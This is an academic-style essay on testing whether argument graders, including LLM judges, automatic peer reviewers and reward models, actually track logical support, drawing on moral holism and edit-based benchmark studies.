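Scott Hill questions whether the bathtub cases are a fair match, because Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, whereas Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Warren Quinn has a different explanation of why the two cases seem equally bad. He thinks killing is much harder to *justify* than letting die, but neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so this difference doesn't make one case worse than the other.

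An argument might conclude that Smith did something terrible because he wanted his cousin dead, the boy was helpless, and Smith held him under. If someone replaces the last premise with "Smith watched him drown and did nothing", a grader who agrees with Rachels can properly leave the score unchanged. Yet the distinction between killing and letting die is the entire case against turning Kamm's trolley. Kagan's criticism therefore rules out carrying a result from one argument to another. A premise worth three points in one argument may not be worth three in the next, and one steady score doesn't show that a grader ignores premises of that kind. The criticism doesn't affect a comparison between two versions of the same argument, because that comparison involves no claim about other arguments.

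### Reasons that change with their company

Dancy's *holism* about reasons is the view that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. In one of his examples, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to think it is red. But if I believe I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that it looks red is a reason to think it is blue.

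Written out as an argument, the example gives a deletion that should *raise* the score:

- The thing in front of me looks red.
- I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue.
- Conclusion: The thing in front of me is red.

Together, the two premises favour blue. Removing the first leaves the colour open, so the conclusion is no longer contradicted, only unsupported.

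Holists have names for these effects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates with a funny remark. The remark's humour is usually a reason to make it. If the remark would also offend, the offence may be a *disabler* (or *defeater*), which stops the humour from being a reason at all. An appreciative audience is an *enabler*, because the humour is a reason only if such an audience is present. An overly sombre mood that the remark would lift is an *intensifier*, which makes the humour a stronger reason.

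Someone might argue that Sam ought to lend Lee a car because Sam promised to. The promise is the only reason given, so deleting it should lower the score sharply. We could then add a disabler, the premise that Lee extracted the promise with threats. If a coerced promise is no reason to do anything, deleting the promise should now make almost no difference, and deleting the premise about the threats should raise the score.

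The angling argument contains an intensifier, P3. The deaths of water birds (P4) seem a stronger objection to a pastime than to people feeding their families, so P4 counts for more when P3 is present. Suppose, on Yanal's method of combining support, that P1, P2 and P3 together confer 0.8 and that P4 confers 0.2 with P3 but only 0.1 without it. Deleting P1 lowers support from 0.84 to 0.2, and deleting P3 lowers it to 0.1. P4 is less separate from the main case than it looked. Stevens (2012), in *Evaluating Premise Relations*, thinks this kind of dependence is normal, and that convergent premises usually give a conclusion more support together than the sum of their separate weights.

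Dancy also objects to judging what a reason contributes by imagining it as the only relevant one. He compares this to judging a footballer's contribution to a win by asking what would have happened with no other players on the field. Deletion, like Vorobej's elimination test, removes one premise and keeps the rest, so his objection doesn't apply to it. But removing a premise may change what the others contribute, just as a team may play differently after losing a player, and the difference in the score then includes those changes.

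### The case for constant weights

*Atomists*, who hold that a reason has the same direction and weight wherever it occurs, can redescribe Dancy's examples. Perhaps Sam's reason was "I promised freely, and what I promised isn't immoral", rather than just "I promised". That larger reason is absent when Lee makes threats, so its weight hasn't changed. Dancy answers that the absence of threats doesn't itself count in favour of lending the car, but only allows the promise to do so. On his view, the larger reason just guarantees that some part of it is a reason. He also sees no obvious point at which the list of conditions would be complete.

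Other critics of holism concede that many reasons vary from case to case but hold that these depend on a core of reasons that don't. W. D. Ross put keeping promises and not causing harm in this core. If Dancy's son expects him in London, for example, that may or may not be a reason to go, depending on whether Dancy promised. Roger Crisp builds the core from the virtues, so an act's honesty or generosity always counts in its favor. Dancy doubts that even these reasons are constant. His example is wiping a torturer's brow, which may be considerate without being any better for it.

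Utilitarianism has the simplest core. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) sets out a version in which causing pain always counts against an action, in proportion to the amount of pain. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), Garrett Cullity takes the middle position that some considerations can count for an action in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Causing pain to an animal is a good candidate for the second group, so P1 is a safer premise to delete than most.

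Holism doesn't have to make reasons unpredictable, because, as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue, reasons could vary according to rules. On their reading of Kant, someone's happiness counts in favour of an action if and only if the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the moral law. Berker raises a harder objection to particularists who reject such rules. He argues that if no finite set of rules governs either which features are reasons or how reasons combine into a verdict, it becomes unclear what "counts in favour" means. In *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), McKeever and Ridge worry that radical holism lets an enormous range of considerations be reasons. That would be a problem for an experimenter who wants a sentence that is certain to be irrelevant. For example, even the online sale of fishing licences might matter if it let children buy them unsupervised.

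Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, accepts holism but still wants to add up the weights of reasons. He gives each reason a *default weight*, which it has apart from any context, and an *embedded weight*, which it has once disablers, intensifiers and the like have taken effect. He adds only the embedded weights. In his example, an act that benefits Bert alone has 10 units of weight in its favour, and so does one that benefits Ernie alone, but an act that benefits both has 18, not the 20 that adding the default weights would give. If each benefit has an embedded weight of 9 when they occur together, the sum is 18.

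Deleting Ernie's benefit lowers the total from 18 to 10. This fall of 8 matches neither the benefit's default weight of 10 nor its embedded weight of 9. Bert's benefit goes back up from 9 to 10, which offsets part of the loss. Even a perfect grader's scores would therefore show only how far apart the two complete arguments are, not how much a premise weighs.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, reaches a related result about the values of states of affairs. Write *v*(X) for the value of X's being the case. The simplest rule of addition is *v*(X and Y) = *v*(X) + *v*(Y). But "X and X" is the same state of affairs as X, so the rule implies that *v*(X) = 2*v*(X), which is possible only if everything has a value of zero. The mistake is to count whatever X and Y share twice. Brown's corrected rule is

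*v*(X and Y) = *v*(X) + *v*(not-X or Y),

where the last term covers only what Y adds to X.

The corrected rule permits the kind of interaction Kagan had in mind. On a view Brown takes from Kant, happiness makes a virtuous person's life better and a vicious person's life worse. If virtue is worth 10 with happiness and 4 without it, and vice is worth −6 with happiness and −2 without it, then happiness adds 6 to the value of a virtuous life and subtracts 4 from the value of a vicious one, which the simple rule forbids. Under the corrected rule, the 6 is the difference in value between "if she is virtuous, she is happy" and "if she is virtuous, she is unhappy". The values of these conditional statements can add up properly even though happiness by itself contributes no constant value. Brown shows that almost any set of values for the wholes can be split into parts that add up in this way.

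People can therefore agree about the value of every whole and disagree about the value of its parts. In *Are there organic unities?*, Dancy (2003) argues that a part's value changes with its context, whereas G. E. Moore held that the part keeps its value while the whole is worth more or less than the sum. An experimenter can avoid this dispute by predicting each result from the two complete versions, and by writing any disablers and enablers into the text so that graders don't have to guess them.

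The promise example suggests a more demanding test that uses four versions of the argument, with and without the promise and with and without the threats. If a grader awards a fixed number of points for mentioning a promise, removing the promise will lower the score by the same amount whether or not Lee made threats. Dancy would expect the removal to lower the score a lot when there are no threats and hardly at all when there are, and so would an atomist who thinks only a free promise is a reason. Only someone who thinks a coerced promise keeps its full weight, and that the threats merely weigh against it, would reject this prediction. The drug example is even less open to dispute, since hardly anyone thinks a red appearance supports "it is red" for a person who has taken the drug.

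### Reasons on the other side

Moral arguments often admit points against their own conclusions. Suppose the argument that angling is wrong begins by conceding that licence fees pay for the restoration of rivers. Deleting this concession makes the argument less candid, but every remaining premise then favours the conclusion, so a reader who goes by the text alone should find the conclusion better supported than before.

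Carl Wellman drew attention to such arguments in 1971. He used the term *conduction* for reasoning that supports a conclusion about a case, without proving it, using premises about that case alone. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) lists his three types. The first has one reason in favour, the second has several, and the third has at least one reason on each side. If angling counts as a single case, deleting P2 turns the original argument into the second type, because the author now lists facts about angling and states no general rule. Adding the concession about rivers turns it into the third.

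Trudy Govier, who developed Wellman's idea, reports in *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* that theorists still dispute what counter-considerations do in an argument and whether "weighing" is the right word for how people handle them. Hitchcock, in *Appeals to considerations*, thinks that weighing is only one way to judge whether the conclusion follows, and that in some of these arguments the conclusion follows conclusively.

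In the angling argument, whether deleting the concession should raise the score depends on P2. An *absolute* principle makes every act of a certain kind wrong overall, while a *contributory* one only makes such an act worse in one respect. If P2 is absolute, P1, P2 and P3 settle the question however many rivers are restored, so deleting the concession should leave the score at the top. If P2 is contributory, the restored rivers count against the conclusion, so deleting the concession should raise the score.

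The concession may not even be a premise. Yu and Zenker (2019) point out that people ordinarily understand an argument's premises as statements the author offers only to support the conclusion, and the sentence about rivers does not fit that description. They treat conductive arguments as part of an exchange between an arguer and a critic. van Laar (2014), in *Arguments that take Counter-considerations into Account*, likewise describes a counter-consideration as part of a critical reaction from a real or imagined opponent. Possin (2016) doubts that conductive arguments are a useful category, because some are ordinary inductive arguments and others are pieces of a longer position paper.

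If the concession belongs to the opponent, deleting it removes none of the author's premises, so a grader may reasonably hold the score steady. Readers who already know about the licence fees have a further reason to do so, because they will remember the rivers whether or not the author mentions them, much as they remember P2. A grader who is scoring overall quality could even lower the score, since an author who ignores a well-known objection has done less to resolve the disagreement.

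An experimenter who deletes sentences automatically will remove concessions along with premises, so someone should first label which sentences are which. If the score measures support, the experimenter should treat either no change or a rise as correct when a concession is removed.

Deleting the author's *answer* to a concession gives a firmer prediction. Suppose the text continues, "but a small tax could pay for the rivers instead." If P2 is contributory, removing this answer leaves the concession unanswered, and the score should fall. Removing both the concession and the answer should leave support roughly unchanged.

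## How is a test built so that a change in score means something?

Suppose a grader gives the angling argument an 8, and then a 7 after someone deletes P1 (hooked fish feel pain). The score fell as predicted, but the loss of support may not be the reason. The new version is also shorter, and the grader might have given the original a 7 on a second reading. To rule out such explanations, an experimenter has to know how much the score moves when an edit doesn't change the support.

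Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, built a test around this comparison. They studied automatic reviewers, which use language models to read a research paper and write a review with a score. They tested whether these reviewers react when a paper's claims no longer follow from its results. This is close to testing for support, although the papers are about AI rather than ethics.

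### Breaking the link between evidence and claim

Dycke and Gurevych divide a paper into four levels. The *method* produces *results*, the results support *conclusions*, and the conclusions together support a *finding*, which is what the paper contributes to knowledge. Judging the method takes outside knowledge. A reader can check the higher links from the paper alone, and those are the links the experiment breaks, in four steps:

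1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts the findings, conclusions and results, notes the passages that state them, and records which supports which.
2. It takes the finding most important to the paper's goal and breaks one link beneath it.
3. It carries the change through to every passage that states the altered claim and leaves the rest of the paper alone.
4. A language model checks the edited paper. If the edit is poor, the process starts again with the next most important finding.

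The result is a *critical edit*, which is meant to change only support. Each of the three kinds has a counterpart in the angling argument.

| Level edited | What the edit does | Example from the papers | Counterpart for angling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Claims more than the conclusions support | A system that beat certain rivals now beats all existing models | "All fishing is wrong" |
| Conclusion | Adds something the results don't show | A 5% gain in accuracy now comes with a further gain of 7% | "So anglers cause pain and lasting injury merely for amusement" |
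| Result | Weakens or reverses the evidence but keeps the claim | A consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807 | "Hooked fish may feel pain" |

The method assumes that a claim needs every result listed under it, so that no redundant result can make up for a broken one.

The test also depends on GPT-4o-mini extracting statements and editing papers correctly. Three postgraduate researchers checked 139 of the extracted statements and found 77% accurate. They then checked 92 edited versions and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% changed no more than necessary. If one critical edit in ten does no damage, the average effect shrinks by about a tenth, which isn't enough to hide a large change in score.

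The checkers' low agreement on whether an edit damaged soundness is more worrying. Their agreement was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though they saw the edits highlighted. Some edits were ambiguous, such as inserting the word "significant" into a claim. Moral arguments are unlikely to be easier to judge, which is a reason to prefer edits whose effect on support hardly anyone would dispute.

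### Neutral edits as the comparison

A *neutral edit* is a change of similar size that should leave support unchanged. Dycke and Gurevych made four kinds: switching sentences between active and passive voice, switching between American and British spelling, adding minor language mistakes, and rearranging the layout. The final collection has 133 papers with 391 critical and 540 neutral versions. The neutral edits were larger on average, changing 771 characters compared with 579 for the critical edits.

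Because both kinds of version come from the same papers, the comparison is a paired one. Write *g*(A) for the score of the original, *g*(A_c) for the critical version and *g*(A_n) for the neutral version. The two effects are

- critical effect = *g*(A_c) − *g*(A)
- neutral effect = *g*(A_n) − *g*(A)

and the difference between them is *g*(A_c) − *g*(A_n). The original's score cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether the paper was brilliant or the grader lenient. The original is still useful for checking that the neutral effect is close to zero, as it should be.

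One of the four neutral edits is questionable because a reviewer may fairly lower an overall score for bad English. This would bring the neutral effect closer to the critical one and make the reviewer look less sensitive to reasoning than it is. Reporting each kind of neutral edit separately would expose the problem.

### No reviewer passed

Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 set-ups. Nine prompted a general model directly: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, a smaller DeepSeek model or Microsoft's Phi-4. They tested most of these models both with and without the conference's guidelines for reviewers. The other three set-ups were purpose-built. TreeReviewer breaks a review into a tree of questions, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer had extra training on peer reviews.

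The three measures for each review were its overall score, its share of positive statements and its number of comments about soundness. A good reviewer should respond to a critical edit with a lower score, a smaller share of positive statements and more comments about soundness. After a correction for multiple tests, none of the 12 reviewers differed significantly between critical and neutral edits on any measure. The smaller DeepSeek model came closest, on positive statements (p = 0.011 before the correction and 0.068 after).

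A result like this can mean that the sample was too small. By a rough calculation that ignores the correction and the grouping of versions by paper, 391 and 540 versions would usually be enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. So the experiment would probably have detected a strong reaction, but it could have missed a weak one.

Dycke and Gurevych also checked that their method could detect a reaction at all. They built an artificial reviewer with information about each flaw. For every edited version, it paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper. If the edit was critical, it also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score by a random amount. The artificial reviewer passed on all three measures.

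Any test of graders should include a control like this, but this one was an easy test of the method because the artificial reviewer was so consistent. Of all the points it made in reviewing either the original or a neutral version, in which nothing important had changed, 96% appeared in both reviews. For the real reviewers, which wrote a fresh review for each version, the figure was only 27% to 57%, depending on the system. The control therefore shows that the method can detect a reaction from a very steady reviewer, but not that it could detect the same reaction from one as erratic as the real reviewers.

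The test also has no human comparison. The three checkers were shown the edits, so their task was much easier than finding a changed decimal in a full paper. Human reviewers might have missed many of these flaws too, or noticed them and not changed their scores.

### Measuring the reaction against the noise

To rank the reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych expressed the difference between the two effects as a multiple of the ordinary variation in the neutral one:

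*z* = |mean critical effect − mean neutral effect| / standard deviation of neutral effects

In an invented example, a grader's scores change by an average of −0.3 after critical edits and −0.2 after neutral edits, and the neutral effects have a standard deviation of 0.4. Then *z* = |−0.3 − (−0.2)| / 0.4 = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Two thirds of the fall after critical edits also occurs when support is unchanged, and the remaining 0.1 is only a quarter of the standard deviation of the neutral effects. A test with only critical edits would show the fall of 0.3 but not how much of it occurs without a change in support.

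Averaged over the three measures, the real reviewers had *z* values between 0.018 and 0.126, and the artificial reviewer had 1.702.

The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign of the difference, which a test of support should keep. If the invented grader's scores had changed by −0.1 after critical edits and −0.2 after neutral ones, *z* would still be 0.25, even though scores would have fallen less for the damaged arguments.

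A small *z* also doesn't rule out a consistent reaction. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), an audit of models that grade edited images, distinguishes whether a score change is larger than the noise from whether it goes in the same direction across many pairs. A teacher who relies on a single score for a single essay needs the change to exceed the noise, but a researcher who averages over hundreds of arguments can use a small change if its direction is consistent.

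### Newer reviewers find more flaws

The reviewers in this experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and later tests had better results. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested newer systems on 115 of the damaged papers and counted how often a review listed the planted error among the paper's weaknesses. The rates ranged from 2% to 27%. The paper's own system, which keeps a log of claims to verify as it reads, had the highest rate. The next best system, which runs on a much larger model, reached 21%.

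The leading commercial models do much better on other collections. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They gave each model either a one-sentence request for a referee report or almost a thousand lines of instructions, and measured the percentage of the errors it found.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
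|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

The longer prompt raised Gemini's rate on machine learning papers by 40 points, so a bad result under one prompt doesn't establish what a model can do. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71 of them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions of information rather than false insertions. Models may therefore also miss the flaws created by premise ablation, which always removes information.

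The best current models, then, can find some faulty reasoning. But these three studies measured whether a reviewer mentions a flaw, not how it scores support. A reviewer can mention a flaw without changing its score. It can also detect a flaw without mentioning it, as when ProReviewer recorded some errors in its log but left them out of its review. Many of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted were also misquoted sources or faulty sums, not conclusions that went beyond their evidence.

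Counting mentions also favours reviewers that complain a lot. In one of Litvak's runs, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many were justified. Zubeldia and colleagues guarded against this by having every system review undamaged copies too. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about those copies were clearly false.

They also planted errors at three levels of severity, and nearly every system's detection rate rose from subtle to blatant errors. A test of support scores can use the same idea. P1 could become "hooked fish almost certainly feel pain", then "hooked fish may feel pain", then "hooked fish are unlikely to feel pain". The support score should fall at each step. A grader is much less likely to get the whole order right by luck than to get a single fall right, and nobody has to decide how large each fall should be.

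### Other reasons for a score to move or stay put

**Fluency and length.** Suppose the angling argument reads, "Hooked fish feel pain. Causing it merely for amusement is wrong." Deleting the first sentence removes P1 but also leaves "it" referring to nothing, and a grader might lower the score because the text is now unclear. Length is harder to deal with, because deleting a premise always shortens the argument. Chen and colleagues point out that each type of edit brings its own change in length, so an experimenter can't separate the effect of the edit type from the effect of length afterwards by comparing large and small edits.

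The better solution is to match the neutral edit to the critical one. An experimenter could include the sentence about fishing licences in the original, then make the critical version by deleting P1 and the neutral version by deleting the licence sentence. Both edits remove one short sentence, but only deleting P1 removes support for the conclusion.

A person still has to check the edits. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), another test with planted errors, validated its edits automatically and then audited 40 of them by hand, covering every error type and all eight subject areas.

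**Noise between repeated scorings.** A grader may score the same text differently each time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured this by resending a random 10% of its whole-rubric grading requests unchanged. The audit of image graders compares each score change with two baselines, one from repeated scoring of the same item and one from sham edits. Both are necessary because a grader can give identical text the same score every time and still change its score when the spelling changes.

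Averaging repeated scores of the same text reduces the first kind of noise. If a grader's scores for one text have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of four independent scorings has a standard deviation of 0.3, because the standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of scorings. But scoring one paraphrase four times doesn't show how the grader would score a different paraphrase. Dycke and Gurevych therefore recommend reporting a reviewer's average over several neutral versions of each paper.

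An argument that already has full marks may lose support without losing points. If a grader would have given the angling argument 11 out of 10, deleting P4 (lost fishing line kills water birds) could lower that to 10.5, and the score would stay at 10. Lenient graders make this more likely. Starting with arguments that score in the middle of the scale leaves room for scores to rise or fall.

Coarse scales hide small changes in a similar way. If a model's developer makes its probabilities available, a test can avoid this by averaging the possible scores, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) did this for essay scores in *Inside the Scorer*. Suppose a model gives a 5 a probability of 60% and a 4 a probability of 40%, for an average of 4.6. If an edit changes these to 55% and 45%, the average falls to 4.55, while the most likely score is still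 5.

A grader's scores may be skewed if it, or a related model, wrote the edits. In Dycke and Gurevych's experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the critical edits, served as one of the reviewers, and classified the statements in the reviews as positive or negative. Phi-4 wrote the neutral edits and served as a reviewer, and DeepReviewer was built on it. A model might favour prose in its own style or overlook a flaw that seemed plausible when it wrote it.

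When different models write the two kinds of edit, the critical and neutral versions differ in style as well as in support. If reviewers favoured GPT-4o-mini's prose, they would score the damaged papers slightly higher, which would offset the penalty for bad reasoning. A preference for a model's own writing can't explain the whole result, since the DeepSeek models wrote none of the edits and did no better. Still, it would be safer to have one model write both kinds of edit and to test reviewers from other model families.

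Zubeldia and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether models tend to miss errors they wrote themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote their astrophysics errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine learning ones. With the long prompt, all three models did better on machine learning than on astrophysics, GPT-5.5 by 20 points, Claude Opus 4.7 by 19, and Gemini, which was looking for its own errors, by 14. A tendency to miss its own errors would explain Gemini's smaller improvement. But each rate has a margin of error of at least five points, and the two fields differ in other ways, so the difference may well be chance.

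### Discrimination and consistency

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from a team at the RAND Corporation that does this kind of testing. The program takes a set of texts and an LLM judge, generates edited versions of the texts, and reports how often the judge gives the expected score. Its *discrimination tests* make changes that should alter the verdict, for example by rewriting an acceptable answer so that it breaks the rules. In *consistency tests*, the program changes the spacing, paraphrases the text, or makes it longer or shorter with the same content, and the verdict should stay the same.

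A judge needs to pass both tests with damaging edits, which should lower its score, and tests with harmless edits, which should leave it unchanged. A judge that gives every argument a 4 would pass every harmless-edit test, and one that lowers its score whenever a text looks edited would pass every damaging-edit test, even though neither is tracking support.

Dev and colleagues tried the program on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. On FORTRESS, a collection about dangerous requests with mostly yes-or-no verdicts, the judges were right on average 83% of the time when they saw the same response again, and 73% to 83% of the time after changes to its layout. When the program rewrote responses to reverse the correct verdict, they were right only 50% of the time, so a report on consistency alone would have made them look more dependable than they were.

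The results closest to moral argument come from PERSUADE, a collection of argumentative essays by school students with scores from 1 to 6.

| Change to the essay | Average rate of matching the expected score |
|---|---|
| None (the same essay again) | 37.5% |
| Layout (three kinds) | 35.0%, 52.5% and 40.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% |
| New essay written to earn a particular score | 68.0% |

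Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does. This is doubtful for the essays, because judges matched the expected score on only 37.5% of unchanged essays (top row of the table), about the same rate as after layout changes.

The program compares each score with a target label, so a judge that consistently marked every essay one point too low would fail all the consistency tests. Measuring consistency requires comparing the judge's score for the edited text with its score for the original, as Dycke and Gurevych did. Most of these tests also used only ten essays, so a single essay can shift a judge's rate by ten percentage points.

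The last row is the only discrimination test for the essays, and it has the family problem again. GPT-4o-mini produced the altered texts, and GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, matched the target 77% of the time, more often than any other judge.

### Edits aimed at one criterion

A score labelled "support" might actually measure overall quality. To find out, an experimenter can damage an argument in one respect at a time and see which scores change. Huang and colleagues prepared damaged answers of this kind from an English test for college students in Taiwan, which human raters score on criteria such as grammar, vocabulary, cohesion and the relevance of the argument. They took 26 strong answers and had a language model rewrite each one once for every criterion that applied, making it worse on that criterion alone and keeping its length within 10% of the original. This produced 104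 damaged answers.

Two trained raters, working separately, compared each damaged answer with its original and each time correctly named the criterion on which it had got worse. This shows that the intended damage was recognisable, but it doesn't rule out other damage. In one answer that the model had filled with spelling mistakes, sentences had also lost their capital letters, which some graders would count under grammar. Raters who check edits to a moral argument should therefore identify what got worse and then check whether anything else did.

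Huang and colleagues then used the answers to examine the internal activity of 25 fairly small open models as they scored. For each criterion, they calculated the average difference in a model's activity between the intact and the damaged answers. They added this difference back while the model was scoring a damaged answer, and measured how far the score rose. If a model handled the criteria separately, the "grammar" difference should raise the score of an answer with damaged grammar more than the "vocabulary" difference does. The matching difference raised scores by 0.007 points more than the others did, which was less than 2% of its effect. Most of the differences raised the score, whichever criterion had been damaged. The exception was the relevance of the argument, the criterion closest to support, whose difference had no detectable effect on the score.

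None of the 25 models had the extra training in following instructions that LLM judges normally get, so the finding may not carry over to stronger graders. But the damaged answers suggest a test that works on any grader, without access to its internals. The grader receives one version of the angling argument without P1 and another with bad grammar, and scores each separately for support and for grammar. Removing P1 should lower only the support score, and bad grammar should lower only the grammar score. If both scores fall in both cases, the grader is reporting one general impression. This test could settle whether that was also true of Ocampo and colleagues' near-identical figures for logic, rhetoric and dialectic.

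People do this too, and psychologists call it the *halo effect*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for it in 12 LLM judges and in human essay raters. In the original analysis, the judges showed clearly more of it than the least affected human raters. When the analysis put judges and humans on a common scale, no judge showed more of it than the more affected of the two human raters on either set of essays. The measured size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how it is calculated.

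A common precaution is to ask the grader to score one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did in its main runs. The grader still sees the spelling mistakes, so the test should include the version with bad grammar either way.

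## What happens when premises are deleted, swapped or weakened?

### Choosing a premise without reading the argument

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied how well BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, could pick out the missing premise of an argument. Each question gave a claim, a reason and two candidate *warrants*, which are assumptions that would connect a reason to a claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would make the same reason support the opposite claim.

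BERT's best run chose the right warrant 77% of the time, while people without training averaged 80%. Niven and Kao found this suspicious, because a question about Google, for example, takes some knowledge of monopolies and search engines that nobody had supplied. They removed the claims and reasons and trained BERT on the warrants alone, and its best run still scored 71%. A warrant can't be right or wrong without an argument to fit, so BERT must have been relying on the wording. The most useful word was "not", which appeared in just one of the two warrants in 64% of the questions. In those questions, the warrant with "not" was the right one 61% of the time.

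Niven and Kao attribute the remaining six points to similar cues, since adding the reason back gained four points and adding the claim back gained two. This sum is less reliable than it looks, because each figure is the best of 20 runs and the runs varied a lot. The median run scored 68% with the warrants alone, 57% with the warrants and the reason, and 71% with the whole argument.

Niven and Kao's second experiment is more convincing. They added a negated copy of every question to the test. The wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes that warrant the right one, and each word then appears equally often in right and wrong warrants. A model that doesn't use the claim will choose the same warrant in both versions and score exactly 50%. BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%. It had trained only on the original questions, where it could do well without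 the claim. When the training set included negated copies, BERT scored above chance, but Niven and Kao attributed this to word patterns that link claims with warrants.

BERT is long obsolete, but the check works on any grader. Someone could give a grader the four angling premises without a conclusion and ask for a support score. If it still gives an 8, it can't be measuring support. The sufficiency classifier that Gurcke and colleagues built has this problem, because it did equally well without conclusions. Niven and Kao's test differs from ordinary ablation in that they retrained BERT for each set of inputs. Retraining shows how well the answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions, whereas deleting text from the input of a finished grader shows what that grader uses.

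### Deleting something the grader can work out

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, edited the inputs to trained reward models, which read a maths question and a worked solution and estimate how likely the solution is to be correct. For each question, a language model wrote several solutions, and Xu and colleagues recorded how often the one the reward model scored highest was right. They then repeated the test with part of the text missing or with each solution paired with the wrong question.

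The table gives the average percentage accuracy on four maths benchmarks. A small general model generated eight solutions per question for the middle column, and a larger model specialised in maths generated 16 per question for the last column.

| What the reward model read | General model | Maths model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Question and full solution | 35.2 | 66.5 |
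| Solution without the question | 32.2 | 66.1 |
| First half of the solution missing | 32.2 | 65.5 |
| Second half of the solution missing | 32.6 | 64.6 |
| Solution with the wrong question | 24.0 | 65.4 |

For the general model, using a reward model to choose among solutions added 10.4 points. The gain fell to 7.4 points when the reward model received no question, and to zero when it received the wrong one. The maths model's results are less informative because the reward model added only about two points even with the right question. Differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise. On one benchmark, with eight solutions to choose from, the reward model chose better without the question (86.4%) than with it (84.6%).

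Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is coherent and don't really understand the problem. I think their results allow a more favorable interpretation of the models.

A worked solution usually repeats the numbers from the question and states what it is working out, so a reader can reconstruct most of the question from it, much as readers supply P2 (causing pain merely for amusement is wrong) in the angling argument. Showing the wrong question prevents this reconstruction. Even a perfect grader would then do no better than the baseline, because none of the candidate solutions answers the question shown and the grader has no reason to prefer any of them.

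Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones. This changed the scores more than removing or mismatching the question did, especially on GSM8K, a collection of word problems. Changing the numbers makes a correct solution wrong, so its score should fall. But they measured each change as |*r* − *r*\*|, where *r* is the score with the original question and *r*\* is the score with the edited one. This measure doesn't distinguish a reward model that correctly lowered such scores from one that raised them by the same amount.

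Deleting a premise from a moral argument is a weak test when the rest of the text still implies the missing premise. Suppose the angling argument ended, "Since anglers hurt fish merely for fun, recreational angling is wrong." Deleting P1 (hooked fish feel pain) and P3 (anglers hook fish merely for amusement) would change the argument very little, because the last sentence repeats both. An experimenter has to delete the repetition too, or contradict the premise, for example by replacing P3 with "Recreational anglers hook fish to eat them."

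The reaction to changed numbers carries over less well to moral arguments. If a question mentions 40 apples and the solution starts from 14, a grader can find the mismatch by comparing digits, and the solution is wrong. Changing P1 to "hooked fish feel slight discomfort" creates no such mismatch, and it weakens the argument without making it worthless. Developers can also train a maths reward model on solutions labelled right or wrong, but nobody has such labels for moral conclusions.

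### Deleting one reason among several

Deleting a reason can also have little effect because another reason provides the same support. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*. They asked four language models whether online texts were toxic and why, devised several measures of how consistent the models' reasons were, and checked the measures by editing the lists of reasons.

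Two of the measures estimate how much new information a model adds when asked whether its list needs more reasons. Deleting a random quarter of these added reasons often had little effect, because models tend to repeat themselves. Mothilal and colleagues then deleted a quarter that the model had stated confidently and that differed from its original reasons, which lowered the two measures by 4% and 3%.

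Swapping reasons seemed to have a much larger effect. Exchanging them between texts lowered a measure of their strength by 17% and a measure of their variety by 22%. In another check, replacing a quarter of the reasons lowered a measure of whether each reason is necessary by 19%.

The comparison isn't fair, though, because part of the 17% and 22% comes from an assumption. Mothilal and colleagues assumed that the model's confidence in an exchanged reason would be lower in its new place, so they halved it. The strength measure is 80% confidence and 20% similarity to the text. A reason with a confidence of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.4 therefore contributes 0.72, and halving the confidence cuts this to 0.40 even if the similarity stays the same. All of these figures also measure how formulas behave, and nobody would use those formulas to grade an argument.

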